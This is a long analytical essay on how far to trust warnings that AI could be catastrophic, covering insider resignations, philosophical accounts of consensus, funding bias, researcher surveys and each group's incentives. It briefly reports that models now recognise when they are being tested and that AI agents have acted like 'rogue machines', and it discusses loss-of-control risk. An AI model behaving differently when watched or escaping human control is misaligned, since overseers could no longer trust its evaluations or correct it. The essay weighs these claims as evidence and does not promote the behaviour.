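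Coxon seems to have planned for some of this. According to paddo, sceptics found that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his posts appeared, so he had talked to the newspaper beforehand. But he would want as many people as possible to hear him whether he believed that everybody was in danger or wanted to be famous, so talking to a newspaper does little to show his motive.

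Coxon also had more reason to expect a week of attention than worldwide fame. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", his post got about 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. In return for that kind of attention, Coxon was giving up a career in the best-paid part of his profession.

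Approval from peers is harder to dismiss. Someone whose friends all think the companies are reckless may find it more uncomfortable to stay than to leave, and their respect may matter more to him than a sum of money that looks huge to a stranger. He can still be sincere, since people generally care about the approval of friends whose views they share. But outsiders who look only at the money will overstate what he gave up.

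### Leaving with the company's beliefs

Hamiel's other objection is more damaging. He thinks people who work on AI live in a bubble and have an exaggerated idea of what they are building, and he notes that Hubinger used to work at Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Someone can resign from a company in disgust and still share its view of the technology. Coxon rejected Anthropic's belief that it had to build superhuman AI before somebody worse did, but he did not reject the belief that superhuman AI was coming soon.

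Insiders can answer that they have first-hand experience. Coxon told Mills that models now realise when someone is testing them, and that people who work with them see this every day. He also criticised the mood inside the companies, where he sometimes noticed an "excessive paranoia" about competitors and China that helped people justify pressing on, so he had not accepted everything he heard there. Still, his sacrifice does not rebut Hamiel's charge, because a person with an exaggerated idea of AI would be just as willing to give up his shares over it.

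People who leave with warnings are also a selected group. Suppose that 2,000 people work at an AI company. If the danger is small, each has a 1 in 500 chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year, because even a safe industry employs some anxious people. If the danger is great, the chance is 1 in 100. We should expect about 4 such resignations a year if the danger is small and 20 if it is great. But the chance of at least one is about 98 per cent if the danger is small and almost 100 per cent if it is great. Learning that somebody has resigned with a warning is therefore almost no evidence of great danger, with a likelihood ratio of 1.02, while learning that 20 people had done so in a year would be strong evidence.

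Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, counted nine other scientists who had resigned with warnings about AI. Their complaints included secrecy and commercial pressure as well as safety. Their companies together employ many thousands of people, and nobody knows how many such resignations there would have been if the AI industry were harmless. The count may also be too low, since Kokotajlo had to risk most of his family's wealth to speak, and others in his position may have signed exit agreements and stayed silent.

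### Sincere people can be wrong

These cases make it very hard to believe that fear of catastrophe inside AI companies is only a marketing line. If it were, Kokotajlo would have been paying 1.7 million dollars to advertise a company he had left, and Coxon would have been promoting Anthropic by accusing it of gambling with people's lives. The cases are much weaker evidence that company heads are sincere, because the heads have given up nothing comparable. But a chief executive who says he is frightened is at least expressing a fear that many people around him sincerely hold.

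People can be sincere and still be wrong. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements saying that Judgment Day would begin on 21 May. He clearly meant it. The AI researchers have far better evidence than he had, but the size of their sacrifice doesn't show how good that evidence is.

Suppose that a resignation removes all doubt about the speaker's sincerity, and that 60 per cent of honest people in his job would come to fear catastrophe if the danger were real. Suppose 30 per cent would fear it even if the danger were not real, because they spend their days with impressive machines and worried colleagues. The likelihood ratio of his warning is then 2, so a listener who thought the danger 10 per cent likely should now think it about 18 per cent likely. The listener should stop at 18 per cent even if the speaker had given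 up ten times as much, because the listener already had no doubt about his sincerity.

To go further, he needs to know what the speaker has seen. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986. He had examined the rubber seals from an earlier cold launch and found that hot gas had leaked past them. Opposing the launch took courage, and his career suffered after he testified about it, but his warning was good evidence because of what he had seen on the seals. The closest equivalents in the AI cases are Robinson's account of how OpenAI prepares its launches, Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan, and Coxon's report that models know when someone is testing them. Outside researchers can check Coxon's report for themselves, regardless of what Coxon gave up.

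## When is agreement among people with different incentives a sign of truth?

A speaker who gives up a fortune to issue a warning can convince listeners that he means it, but he can still be wrong. Several people seem less likely to be wrong in the same way, especially if they have little in common. If a builder, a professor and a retired lorry driver all say that a bridge is about to collapse, most people will stay off it. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about when this kind of reasoning works. They mostly write about scientists, but the problem is the same for anyone who can't check the evidence and has to rely on who agrees with whom.

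### Why a varied group seems trustworthy

The number of people who agree means little by itself. The philosopher Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand such followers add no evidence to the guru's own opinion. In Goldman's view, a second person's agreement is evidence only if that person would be more likely to agree with the claim if it were true than if it were false. The second person must therefore have formed the opinion at least partly independently, perhaps by running an experiment or thinking critically about what he heard.

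The philosopher Boaz Miller pointed out a difficulty with this in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013). Scientists on a large project rely on one another's results, so their opinions are far from independent. Yet they divide up the work and catch each other's mistakes, and most people would trust their joint conclusion more than one any of them would have reached alone.

Aviezer Tucker, a philosopher of history, avoids the difficulty by looking at whole groups. In *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge* (2004), he argues that knowledge is the best explanation for a group's agreement if the group is uncoerced, varied and large enough. Soviet biologists were coerced, because those who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of how organisms adapt risked the Gulag. A group is varied enough if its members do not share an interest, ideology or bias that could explain their agreement. According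 to Miller, Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment, in which a drug probably caused the patients' recovery if it is the only thing they have in common. Likewise, knowledge probably caused a shared belief if the people who hold it have nothing else in common.

The group has to be large because members of a small one may have connections that outsiders can't see. Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes Tucker's example of four scientists who agree but may turn out to be a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote to get tenure. Tucker thinks a few hundred people in different places, institutions and professions are usually enough. But if only a handful of people are competent to judge a question, he says, outsiders can't treat their agreement as a sign of knowledge and have to follow their reasoning instead.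 This is a problem for anyone relying on AI insiders, since few people have worked with unreleased models and many of those have worked for the same two or three companies.

Tucker also compares those who accept evolution, who include people of many faiths and of none, with creationists, who by his account are all biblical fundamentalists and almost all American Protestants. He concludes that their reading of Genesis explains the creationists' dissent better than any evidence does. Tucker is surely right about evolution, but he overlooks the many Muslims who also reject it. Listeners can easily misjudge how varied a group is, especially if they already think it is wrong.

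Godfrey's own use of the test shows another weakness. He uses it to defend people who doubt that Jesus existed, pointing out that they include atheists, Buddhists and even some Christians. Very few historians share their doubt. Almost any opinion has a few supporters among every kind of person, so a short list of varied names is easy to compile and proves little. A listener needs to know what share of each kind holds the opinion.

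### Agreement by accident

In *Consensus in Science*, Miriam Solomon (2001) denies that consensus has any special standing, because science has often made progress without it. Her book from the same year, *Social Empiricism*, explains how scientists can come to agree without good reason. Each scientist sees only part of the evidence and has a personal mix of influences, which may include a theory's successful predictions, but also ideology, pride or a taste for simple theories. Sometimes these influences push almost everyone towards one theory while a rival with successes of its own gets little attention. This is accidental aggregation, which is agreement that arises because people's separate interests or biases happen to favour the same view.

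Tucker thought such accidents were too unlikely to worry about. Suppose a community contains five factions, each with its own bias, and each bias has a 60 per cent chance of leading its faction to accept a certain theory. The chance that all five accept it is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 per cent. With twenty factions, it is about 1 in 27,000. But if the theory is true and everyone can see the evidence, all the factions have the same reason to accept it.

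Miller has two answers. One is that biases often do point the same way, as they did with stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. Miller finds several unrelated reasons why the mistake lasted. In 1954 a prominent scientist named Palmer published a paper that seemed to refute the bacterial theory. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in anything as acidic as a stomach. Drug companies sold patented acid-reducing medicines that patients took for years, and had little interest in a cure that needed one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

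The doctors may have been less biased than this suggests. Miller notes that Paul Thagard, another philosopher, thinks they kept the acid theory because the bacterial one did not explain the evidence well until the 1980s. Even if Thagard is right, thousands of doctors in many countries agreed on a false theory, and an outsider who trusted them because of their numbers would have been wrong too.

Miller also answers that Tucker calculated the chance that everybody agrees, whereas real agreements nearly always have a few dissenters. If each of 100 people independently has a 95 per cent chance of believing something, the chance that all of them believe it is only about 0.6 per cent, but the chance that at least 90 do is almost 99 per cent. Separate biases can therefore produce overwhelming agreement quite easily if each is strong and they all favour the same belief.

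Miller gives a later example in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. The leaders of the world's orthodox religions contradict one another on the most basic questions of doctrine, yet they all reject homosexuality. Miller thinks this agreement doesn't make their view more credible, because people with opinions on many subjects are bound to agree on some. The example is imperfect because Judaism, Christianity and Islam share some history and scriptures, so their agreement may be inherited rather than accidental, though inherited agreement wouldn't make the view more credible either.

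In a 2014 reply, Tucker still held that many different biases are unlikely to lead everyone to the same belief, and that a single cause, such as expertise or one overwhelming bias, better explains complete agreement. But he accepted Miller's point that different causes can produce widespread agreement if each is strong enough. This concession matters for the warnings about AI because agreement about them is far from complete. Several heads of large technology companies have dismissed the danger.

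Tucker also observed that even two unreliable witnesses can be convincing if they are independent and what they agree on was very improbable beforehand. If two strangers report the same seven-character number plate, they almost certainly saw it. A general warning that AI could be catastrophic is much less specific. A speaker either gives it or doesn't, so two speakers can easily agree by coincidence. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had separately worked out the same detailed way for things to go wrong, but people who read the same books can also pick up the same details.

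### What Miller asks of an agreement

Miller calls an agreement a knowledge-based consensus if the best explanation for it is that the parties know the thing they agree on. A listener has to rule out other explanations first. The parties may be right by luck, like someone who reads a stopped clock at a moment when it is correct. Misleading evidence or a shared prejudice may have fooled them all. Or they may have chosen to agree for reasons unrelated to the truth.

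In 1956 leading American geneticists signed a National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation, although they seriously disagreed about how much radiation was safe. Miller cites the historian John Beatty, who found that they hid their differences partly because they feared physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and partly because they thought the public couldn't handle uncertainty. Neither motive was especially bad, but the eminent signatures were still weaker evidence for the report's conclusions than a reader would have assumed.

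Miller proposes three conditions that make knowledge the most likely explanation for agreement: social calibration, apparent consilience of evidence and social diversity. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

Social calibration means that the parties use words the same way and share basic standards of evidence. A United Nations conference on population in Cairo in 1994 produced a document that many governments could accept, in part because each could interpret terms like "reproductive rights" as it pleased. That kind of agreement can't be knowledge, because the parties don't all agree on any one thing. Sometimes they do agree on something narrower. Physicists use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics while disagreeing about what it implies about reality, so Miller would credit them with knowing only the mathematics. Similarly, if one speaker fears a machine that escapes human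 control and another fears terrorists who use AI to design a virus, a listener can count them as agreeing that AI could contribute to something terrible, but not that a machine could escape human control.

Apparent consilience of evidence means that different kinds of evidence all seem to support the same conclusion, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. If a biologist sees the same pattern through several types of microscope, a quirk of one instrument is unlikely to have caused it. Tucker's varied groups are useful mainly because people with different training tend to look at different evidence, but Miller objects that they do not always. If a hundred people from a hundred professions have all read the same article, they have one piece of evidence between them, so a listener should ask about the evidence directly.

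Miller uses a thought experiment to show why social diversity is also necessary. Suppose scientists agree that breathing other people's cigarette smoke does not cause lung cancer. Population surveys find no link, and chemists find that smoke becomes less harmful as it reacts with the open air. The studies use different methods and do not seem to share any dubious assumption. Then we learn that tobacco companies funded all of them, at least in part. Most people would immediately stop trusting the consensus, even though no measurement has changed. The companies may have rewarded leading researchers for finding evidence that suited the industry, and everyone else may have been sincerely persuaded by it.

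So a listener should want the agreement to include researchers without tobacco money, and non-smokers as well as smokers. Miller adds that diversity protects against influences nobody has thought of. Doctors who run a drug trial assign patients to treatments at random for much the same reason, because this balances out unknown differences between patients as well as known ones.

The funding gives the listener a reason to stop treating the scientists' agreement as evidence, but it doesn't show that their conclusion is false. As Miller points out, an agreement that is not knowledge-based can still be correct, and the people who share it may have excellent reasons that an expert could check.

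### Can better methods replace diversity?

Jacob Stegenga, a philosopher of medicine, thinks the quality of a consensus depends on how people assess the evidence, and only indirectly on who they are. His *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* (2014) discusses meetings at which experts try to settle a scientific question. He wants any method of combining evidence to include everything relevant, account for the many ways evidence can be good or bad, and narrow the range of conclusions people draw from it.

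Each demand helps prevent a different failure. Someone who wants to know whether a chemical harms children could collect every available study and average the results, but the average would be nearly worthless if some cell cultures were contaminated and the studies of people covered only adults. A panel could end its disagreements by adopting whichever theory its oldest member prefers, but that would narrow the conclusions without improving them. Stegenga thinks expert meetings usually consider plenty of evidence from several angles but are less good at narrowing disagreement.

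In Miller's summary of their dispute, Stegenga accepts that varied groups tend to gather more evidence and examine it in more ways. But he sees variety as a means to those ends, and believes that more rigorous methods can stop assessors from reading whatever they like into the evidence. He thinks too much variety may even make it harder to settle anything. A defender of Stegenga could say that the tobacco-funded evidence only seemed varied and strong, so a good enough method would have exposed it. Miller replies in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) that to discover the problem, people would still need either a diverse group or an awareness that they lacked one.

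Medicine has the best evidence on who is right, because researchers usually disclose who funded a trial. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) compared studies funded by the makers of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Cochrane reviews are a series that doctors use to summarise medical evidence. This one drew on 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review's summary reports that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked. At that rate, if 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would.

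The ratio describes how often sponsored studies favour the product, not how much they exaggerate. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers compared the size of the benefits, but the reviewers could not combine them because the papers reported their data too differently. As with the cancer-drug reports that Goldman discussed, companies' choice of what to test may explain part of the gap.

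Lundh and colleagues' most important conclusion for Stegenga is that the standard checks for bias could not explain the bias they found in sponsored studies. These checks include whether a trial assigned patients to treatments fairly, kept track of them and reported all its outcomes. A journal version of the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), reports no difference between sponsored and other studies on these points. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. An assessor who relied on the checks would therefore have rated the sponsored studies at least as highly as the others.

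A sponsor can influence a result in many other ways. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists some that the reviewers suggested, including the choice of question, the study design, the analysis and the "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company can compare its new drug with too small a dose of an old one in an otherwise impeccable trial.

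Stegenga could answer that doctors need better checks, and one of the reviewers' results supports this. In sponsored studies, the conclusions matched the results 0.83 times as often as in other studies. Anyone who reads both parts of a paper carefully can notice a mismatch without knowing who paid for the study. But a reader who does know has a good reason to look for one, and a reader who can't follow the statistics may have little besides the funding to judge by. Until somebody invents checks that catch most of the bias, Miller's advice is safer for outsiders.

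Adding more studies does not solve the problem if the same kind of sponsor pays for all of them, because random errors tend to cancel out but errors that lean the same way do not. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes a review of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The industry concerned was the only sponsor of 16 studies that tested a drink's effects through interventions such as human trials. None of the 16 reported an unfavourable result, which would look like overwhelming evidence to a reader who didn't know who had funded them. Among 19 similar studies with mixed funding or no industry funding, 7 reported one.

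### The arithmetic of three warnings

In Miller's thought experiment, a single influence, tobacco money, affected everybody, whereas in his history of ulcers, separate influences happened to favour the same mistake. Both make agreement less informative, but a listener has to guard against them in different ways, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose three speakers each warn of a danger with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.4 if it is not. One warning then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the speakers are independent, all three warn with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if the danger is real and 0.4³ = 0.064 if it is not, so the three warnings together have a likelihood ratio of 8.

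Now suppose a common cause, such as a shared funder or teacher, has a 0.3 chance of making all three warn whatever the facts are. Otherwise, they are independent, as before. The chance that all three warn is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.512, or 0.658, if the danger is real, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.064, or 0.345, if it is not. The ratio falls to about 1.9.

Finally, suppose that the speakers have no common cause but each gains something by warning. Each still has a 0.8 chance of warning if the danger is real, but now has a 0.7 chance if it is not. The ratio is 0.512 divided by 0.343, or about 1.5. The last column of the table is for a listener who thought the danger 10 per cent likely before hearing anyone, as in the earlier calculation for a single developer.

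| What the listener believes about the three speakers | Chance that all warn if the danger is real | Chance that all warn if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the danger is real, after the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with nothing to gain | 0.512 | 0.064 | 8 | 47% |
| A 0.3 chance of a common cause | 0.658 | 0.345 | 1.9 | 18% |
| Independent, but each gains by warning | 0.512 | 0.343 | 1.5 | 14% |

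Even a fairly small suspicion of a common cause makes agreement much weaker evidence. If the chance of a common cause is 0.3, three warnings are worth slightly less than one warning from a speaker the listener knows to be independent, which has a likelihood ratio of 2. This is because three independent speakers seldom all warn when there is no danger, whereas a common cause would make them all warn every time. After hearing all three, this listener should think it about 80 per cent likely that a common cause is at work.

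Money is only one possible common cause of agreement. Miller describes how the experts advising the British government early in 2020 agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical against COVID-19. Two parliamentary committees later blamed "a degree of groupthink" among the advisers and the government. The advisers presumably had no financial reason to oppose lockdowns. They had been listening mostly to each other, and the committees thought they had not been open enough to other countries' approaches.

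Adding more speakers who agree can make a suspicious listener less confident that the danger is real. If ten people all warn, and the chance of a common cause is still 0.3, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25. Ten independent speakers would all warn only about 11 per cent of the time even if the danger were real, so a common cause explains their unanimity much better. If nine warn and the tenth does not, a cause that makes everybody warn can't have been at work, and the ratio rises to about 171. Real influences hardly ever control everyone, so one dissenter is never as strong evidence as that figure suggests, but the dissent is still some evidence that the others were free to disagree.

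Philosophers have reached similar conclusions without the arithmetic. Finnur Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, argues that disagreement among experts gives outsiders a reason to trust what the experts agree on. Miller thinks complete unanimity counts somewhat against a consensus, because a few people in a varied group would probably resist even compelling evidence. If nobody does, somebody may have silenced them.

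If the speakers are independent but all profit from warning, each extra speaker adds only a little evidence. It would take 16 of them to provide as much evidence as three independent speakers with nothing to gain.

### Difference is not enough

People who defend a claim often point out that its supporters have different incentives. This is a good reply to the suspicion that their agreement has a common cause, since no single paymaster is likely to have influenced them all. In the example, it moves the ratio from 1.9 back towards 8. But it doesn't address the suspicion that each supporter gains separately from the claim.

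Suppose a couple want to buy a house, and the seller, the estate agent and the mortgage broker all tell them it is sound. The seller wants to move to Spain, the agent wants a commission and the broker wants a fee. But all three need the sale to go through, so the couple learn very little from their agreement. They would learn more from a surveyor who charges the same fee whatever he finds. They would learn most from a rival bidder who admitted that the house was sound, because he would like them to drop out.

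A warning can be stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest. A fourth speaker who loses by warning might do so with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. He would often keep quiet about a real danger, but he would seldom raise a false alarm. His warning alone has a likelihood ratio of 8, the same as the combined warnings of three independent speakers with nothing to gain. Adding it to the warnings of the three who profit from warning would raise the combined ratio from 1.5 to about 12. A warning from a speaker with no interest either way, who warns with the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, would raise it only to about 3.

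For agreement to be strong evidence, then, some of those who agree should have an incentive to deny the claim, or at least not all of them should have an incentive to support it. The fourth speaker also has to be independent, because his sacrifice adds little if he learned everything he knows from the other three.

An agreement can pass this test even if many people profit from it. Drug companies sell AIDS treatments and vaccines, so they benefit from the beliefs that HIV causes AIDS and that childhood vaccines are safe. Miller notes that people who dispute these beliefs are arguing against the companies' financial interests. The companies' support for the beliefs is therefore weak evidence. But public health services agree with the companies, even though they pay for the drugs and vaccines and could save a great deal of money if the sceptics were right. A listener can ignore what the companies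 say and still have ample reason to believe that HIV causes AIDS.

Agreement between people with opposed incentives is especially useful when nobody is sure whether a claim helps or hurts the person making it, as with AI developers, who may gain or lose by alarming people. Suppose two drivers are suing each other over a crash and both say the traffic light was red. The judge does not need to work out which driver the red light helps, because whichever driver it hurts had a reason to deny it. The judge only has to worry that both are mistaken, perhaps because neither was looking at the light and both later heard it was red from the same passer-by.

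## How varied are the incentives of those who agree that AI could be catastrophic?

People who say that AI could be catastrophic include company heads, professors, a Franciscan friar and a retired admiral. A list of names proves little, so surveys, which also count the people who disagree, are a better place to start.

### What AI researchers tell surveys

An April 2026 Nature article on whether warnings of AI doom are realistic reported that 3 per cent of AI researchers name extinction as their top worry. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) traces the figure to a team at University College London. The team's paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), reports that in the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and analysed 4,260 replies. The paper gives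 a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, puts the rate at 4 per cent in its *FAQ*, roughly the share whose answers the team used.

The researchers asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk got 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people.

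Intelligibberish's headline is wrong, because someone can worry about the apocalypse while worrying more about something else. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI is certain to spread misinformation and 5 per cent likely to cause extinction. If they all name misinformation as their top worry because it is already happening, a survey of top worries will correctly find that nobody names extinction, and a survey of probabilities will correctly find a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction.

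The 3 per cent also depends on how the team divided up the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, mentions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* a larger group who worried about controlling advanced AI. The team had separate topics for "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these account for at most 12 per cent, because one answer could count under up to three topics. Some of those people may not have had a catastrophe in mind, and adding up the various kinds of misuse in the same way would give nearly 25 per cent.

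The best-known survey that asked for probabilities dates from October 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 authors from leading AI conferences and one journal. Of these, 2,778 (15 per cent) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that each person received one of three questions about extinction. One asked how likely future progress in AI was to wipe out humanity, or to disempower it just as severely and permanently. The median answer was 5 per cent. Another asked only about extinction or disempowerment that happens because humans cannot control AI. This narrower event can't be more likely, but the median answer was 10 per cent. People who had thought carefully about these probabilities would probably not have given the narrower event a higher median.

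Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. AI Impacts also asked some respondents how far people's concerns about AI come from misunderstanding the research, and 55 per cent said to a large extent or almost entirely.

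Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond to the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts answers that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of superhuman machines gave the same median of 5 per cent. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* notes that some groups were about one and a half times as likely as others to respond, and guesses that if 40 per cent of respondents seem concerned, the true share of researchers might be 30 or 50 per cent.

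Campaigners do not always quote the newest figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a 2022 survey in which 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. When AI Impacts surveyed almost four times as many people a year later, the figure fell to 38 per cent.

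Researchers in companies do not express fear of extinction more often than professors do, although we might expect them to if that fear were good for business. Karanam reports that the 3 per cent figure was about the same in industry and academia, and AI Impacts found a median of at least 5 per cent in both. O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent against 4) and to agree that the public worries too much. This is decent evidence against a purely commercial explanation of the fear, although most of the company researchers probably did not work for a frontier developer.

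### Newer forecasts, and who gives them

Both surveys of researchers came before the AI agents of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has more recent estimates from an expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, as 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Few of them have an obvious reason to promote AI companies. The 277 experts who answered one round included 57 from industry, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

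Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans by then. So a good deal of the disagreement about catastrophe may be disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

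People who choose to spend time on the subject give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, whose median estimate beforehand was about 50 per cent. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covered 59 people due to attend a "summit on existential security". A commenter pointed out that AI ethicists, who tend to be sceptical about extinction, were unlikely to attend. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, are at the other extreme. Grace and colleagues cite their 2022 estimates.

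| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no date | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
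| Audience at a Harvard event | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no date | 50% |

The questions and dates differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the range is so wide that it would be a mistake to quote any one row as what "experts" think. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. This is probably partly because studying the arguments makes people worried, and partly because worried people are more likely to study them.

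Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that people who state such probabilities are giving "their gut feeling". Even so, a gut feeling of 5 per cent from thousands of researchers shows that most of them consider extinction possible, though not that they expect it. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

### What each group gains by warning

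Company heads can gain investors and lose political goodwill by warning, so they have incentives both to warn and to stay quiet. Safety researchers have a clearer interest, because they would lose their jobs if everybody decided that AI was harmless and might lose them if everybody decided that nothing could be done. The most convenient belief for them is that the danger is serious and that more research would reduce it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback and founded a safety research group, said publicly in September that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment", as Axios reported. He may well be right, but a warning that implies a need for alignment research benefits someone who does that research. Safety researchers who own shares in an AI company also have a reason to avoid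 alarming its investors.

Academics without company ties have weaker incentives. A few run centres that depend on donors who worry about extinction. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, leads one at Berkeley that has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. But an ordinary professor of machine learning gets grants and students because people are enthusiastic about AI, and probably doesn't want the field restricted. The professors who answered the AI Impacts survey had even less to gain, since their names were not attached to their answers and their pay did not depend on what they said.

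Campaign groups need donations, and people donate more readily to prevent a disaster than an inconvenience. Techdirt calls this "AI Panic as a Business" and is harder on campaigners than on Altman, who at least has a product to sell. The charge is fair, but it applies equally to every charity that warns of a danger, including cancer charities.

Some donors also own AI companies, so they may have more to gain than their giving suggests. According to Techdirt, the Future of Life Institute was launched in 2015 with 10 million dollars from Elon Musk, and his foundation supplied 3.5 million of its 4 million euro budget for 2021. In March 2023, the institute called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and Musk registered his own AI company the same month. A pause would have helped the new company catch up with OpenAI. But Musk had been warning about AI for years before he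 registered it.

Officials have mixed incentives to warn about AI. They get blamed for disasters they failed to foresee, and a new danger can bring a ministry or agency more money and power, but they also want AI companies to invest in their countries. In October 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, began a project on what national security professionals think of AI. Its *AI and the Future of National Security* reports "urgent concerns over AI catastrophic risks" from a survey of 111 of them. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, says they were asked to weigh the risks, including loss of control, against the pressure to use AI. They are more interesting witnesses than campaigners because their own institutions want the technology.

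Reassurance from someone who usually warns, such as Yoshua Bengio, also deserves extra weight. The International AI Safety Report, which he chairs and dozens of governments support, found in its 2026 edition that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. Axios adds that AI agents have since acted in ways that resemble the rogue machines people fear, so the reassurance may not last.

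Religious leaders do not own AI companies, but they have an interest in moral authority, and a machine that rivals the human mind gives them something important to speak about. In *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025), the Vatican discussed AI weapons and wrote that scientists' concern about an existential risk "demands serious attention". A cardinal who repeats what Hinton has said may persuade many Catholics, but he adds almost no evidence about machines, since he would have repeated it whether or not Hinton was right.

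### The October 2025 statement

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, had the most varied signatories. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 800 people signed at first, and tens of thousands soon joined them. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but also Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry signed too, as did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised Pope Francis on AI.

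Bannon and Rice share no employer or party that would explain why both signed. But before calling for a ban, the statement listed worries ranging from lost jobs and civil liberties to extinction, and a signer needed to share only one of them. Bannon had long campaigned against the power of technology billionaires, whom a ban would hurt. An admiral might care more about national security and a friar about human dignity. This comes close to accidental aggregation. The signatures are good evidence that very different people want a ban, but much weaker evidence that they all think AI could kill everyone.

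Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 but not this one. They may have thought a ban unworkable. A ban would also have stopped their companies from building what investors had paid for, whereas the earlier statement did not require them to give up anything. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, did sign, which is better evidence of sincerity than signing the earlier statement because the ban would have ended his employer's main project.

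### What each group gains by dismissing the danger

Chip makers sell more when AI companies build larger models, and they lose sales when governments restrict exports or computing power. Nvidia therefore has an obvious reason to play down AI's dangers by comparing it to a microwave. Investors in AI startups usually want fewer rules as well. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen used Yandle's distinction between bootleggers and Baptists to argue that some of the people warning about AI were paid to do so. His investment firm owns stakes in many AI companies, so the argument, if accepted, applies to him too.

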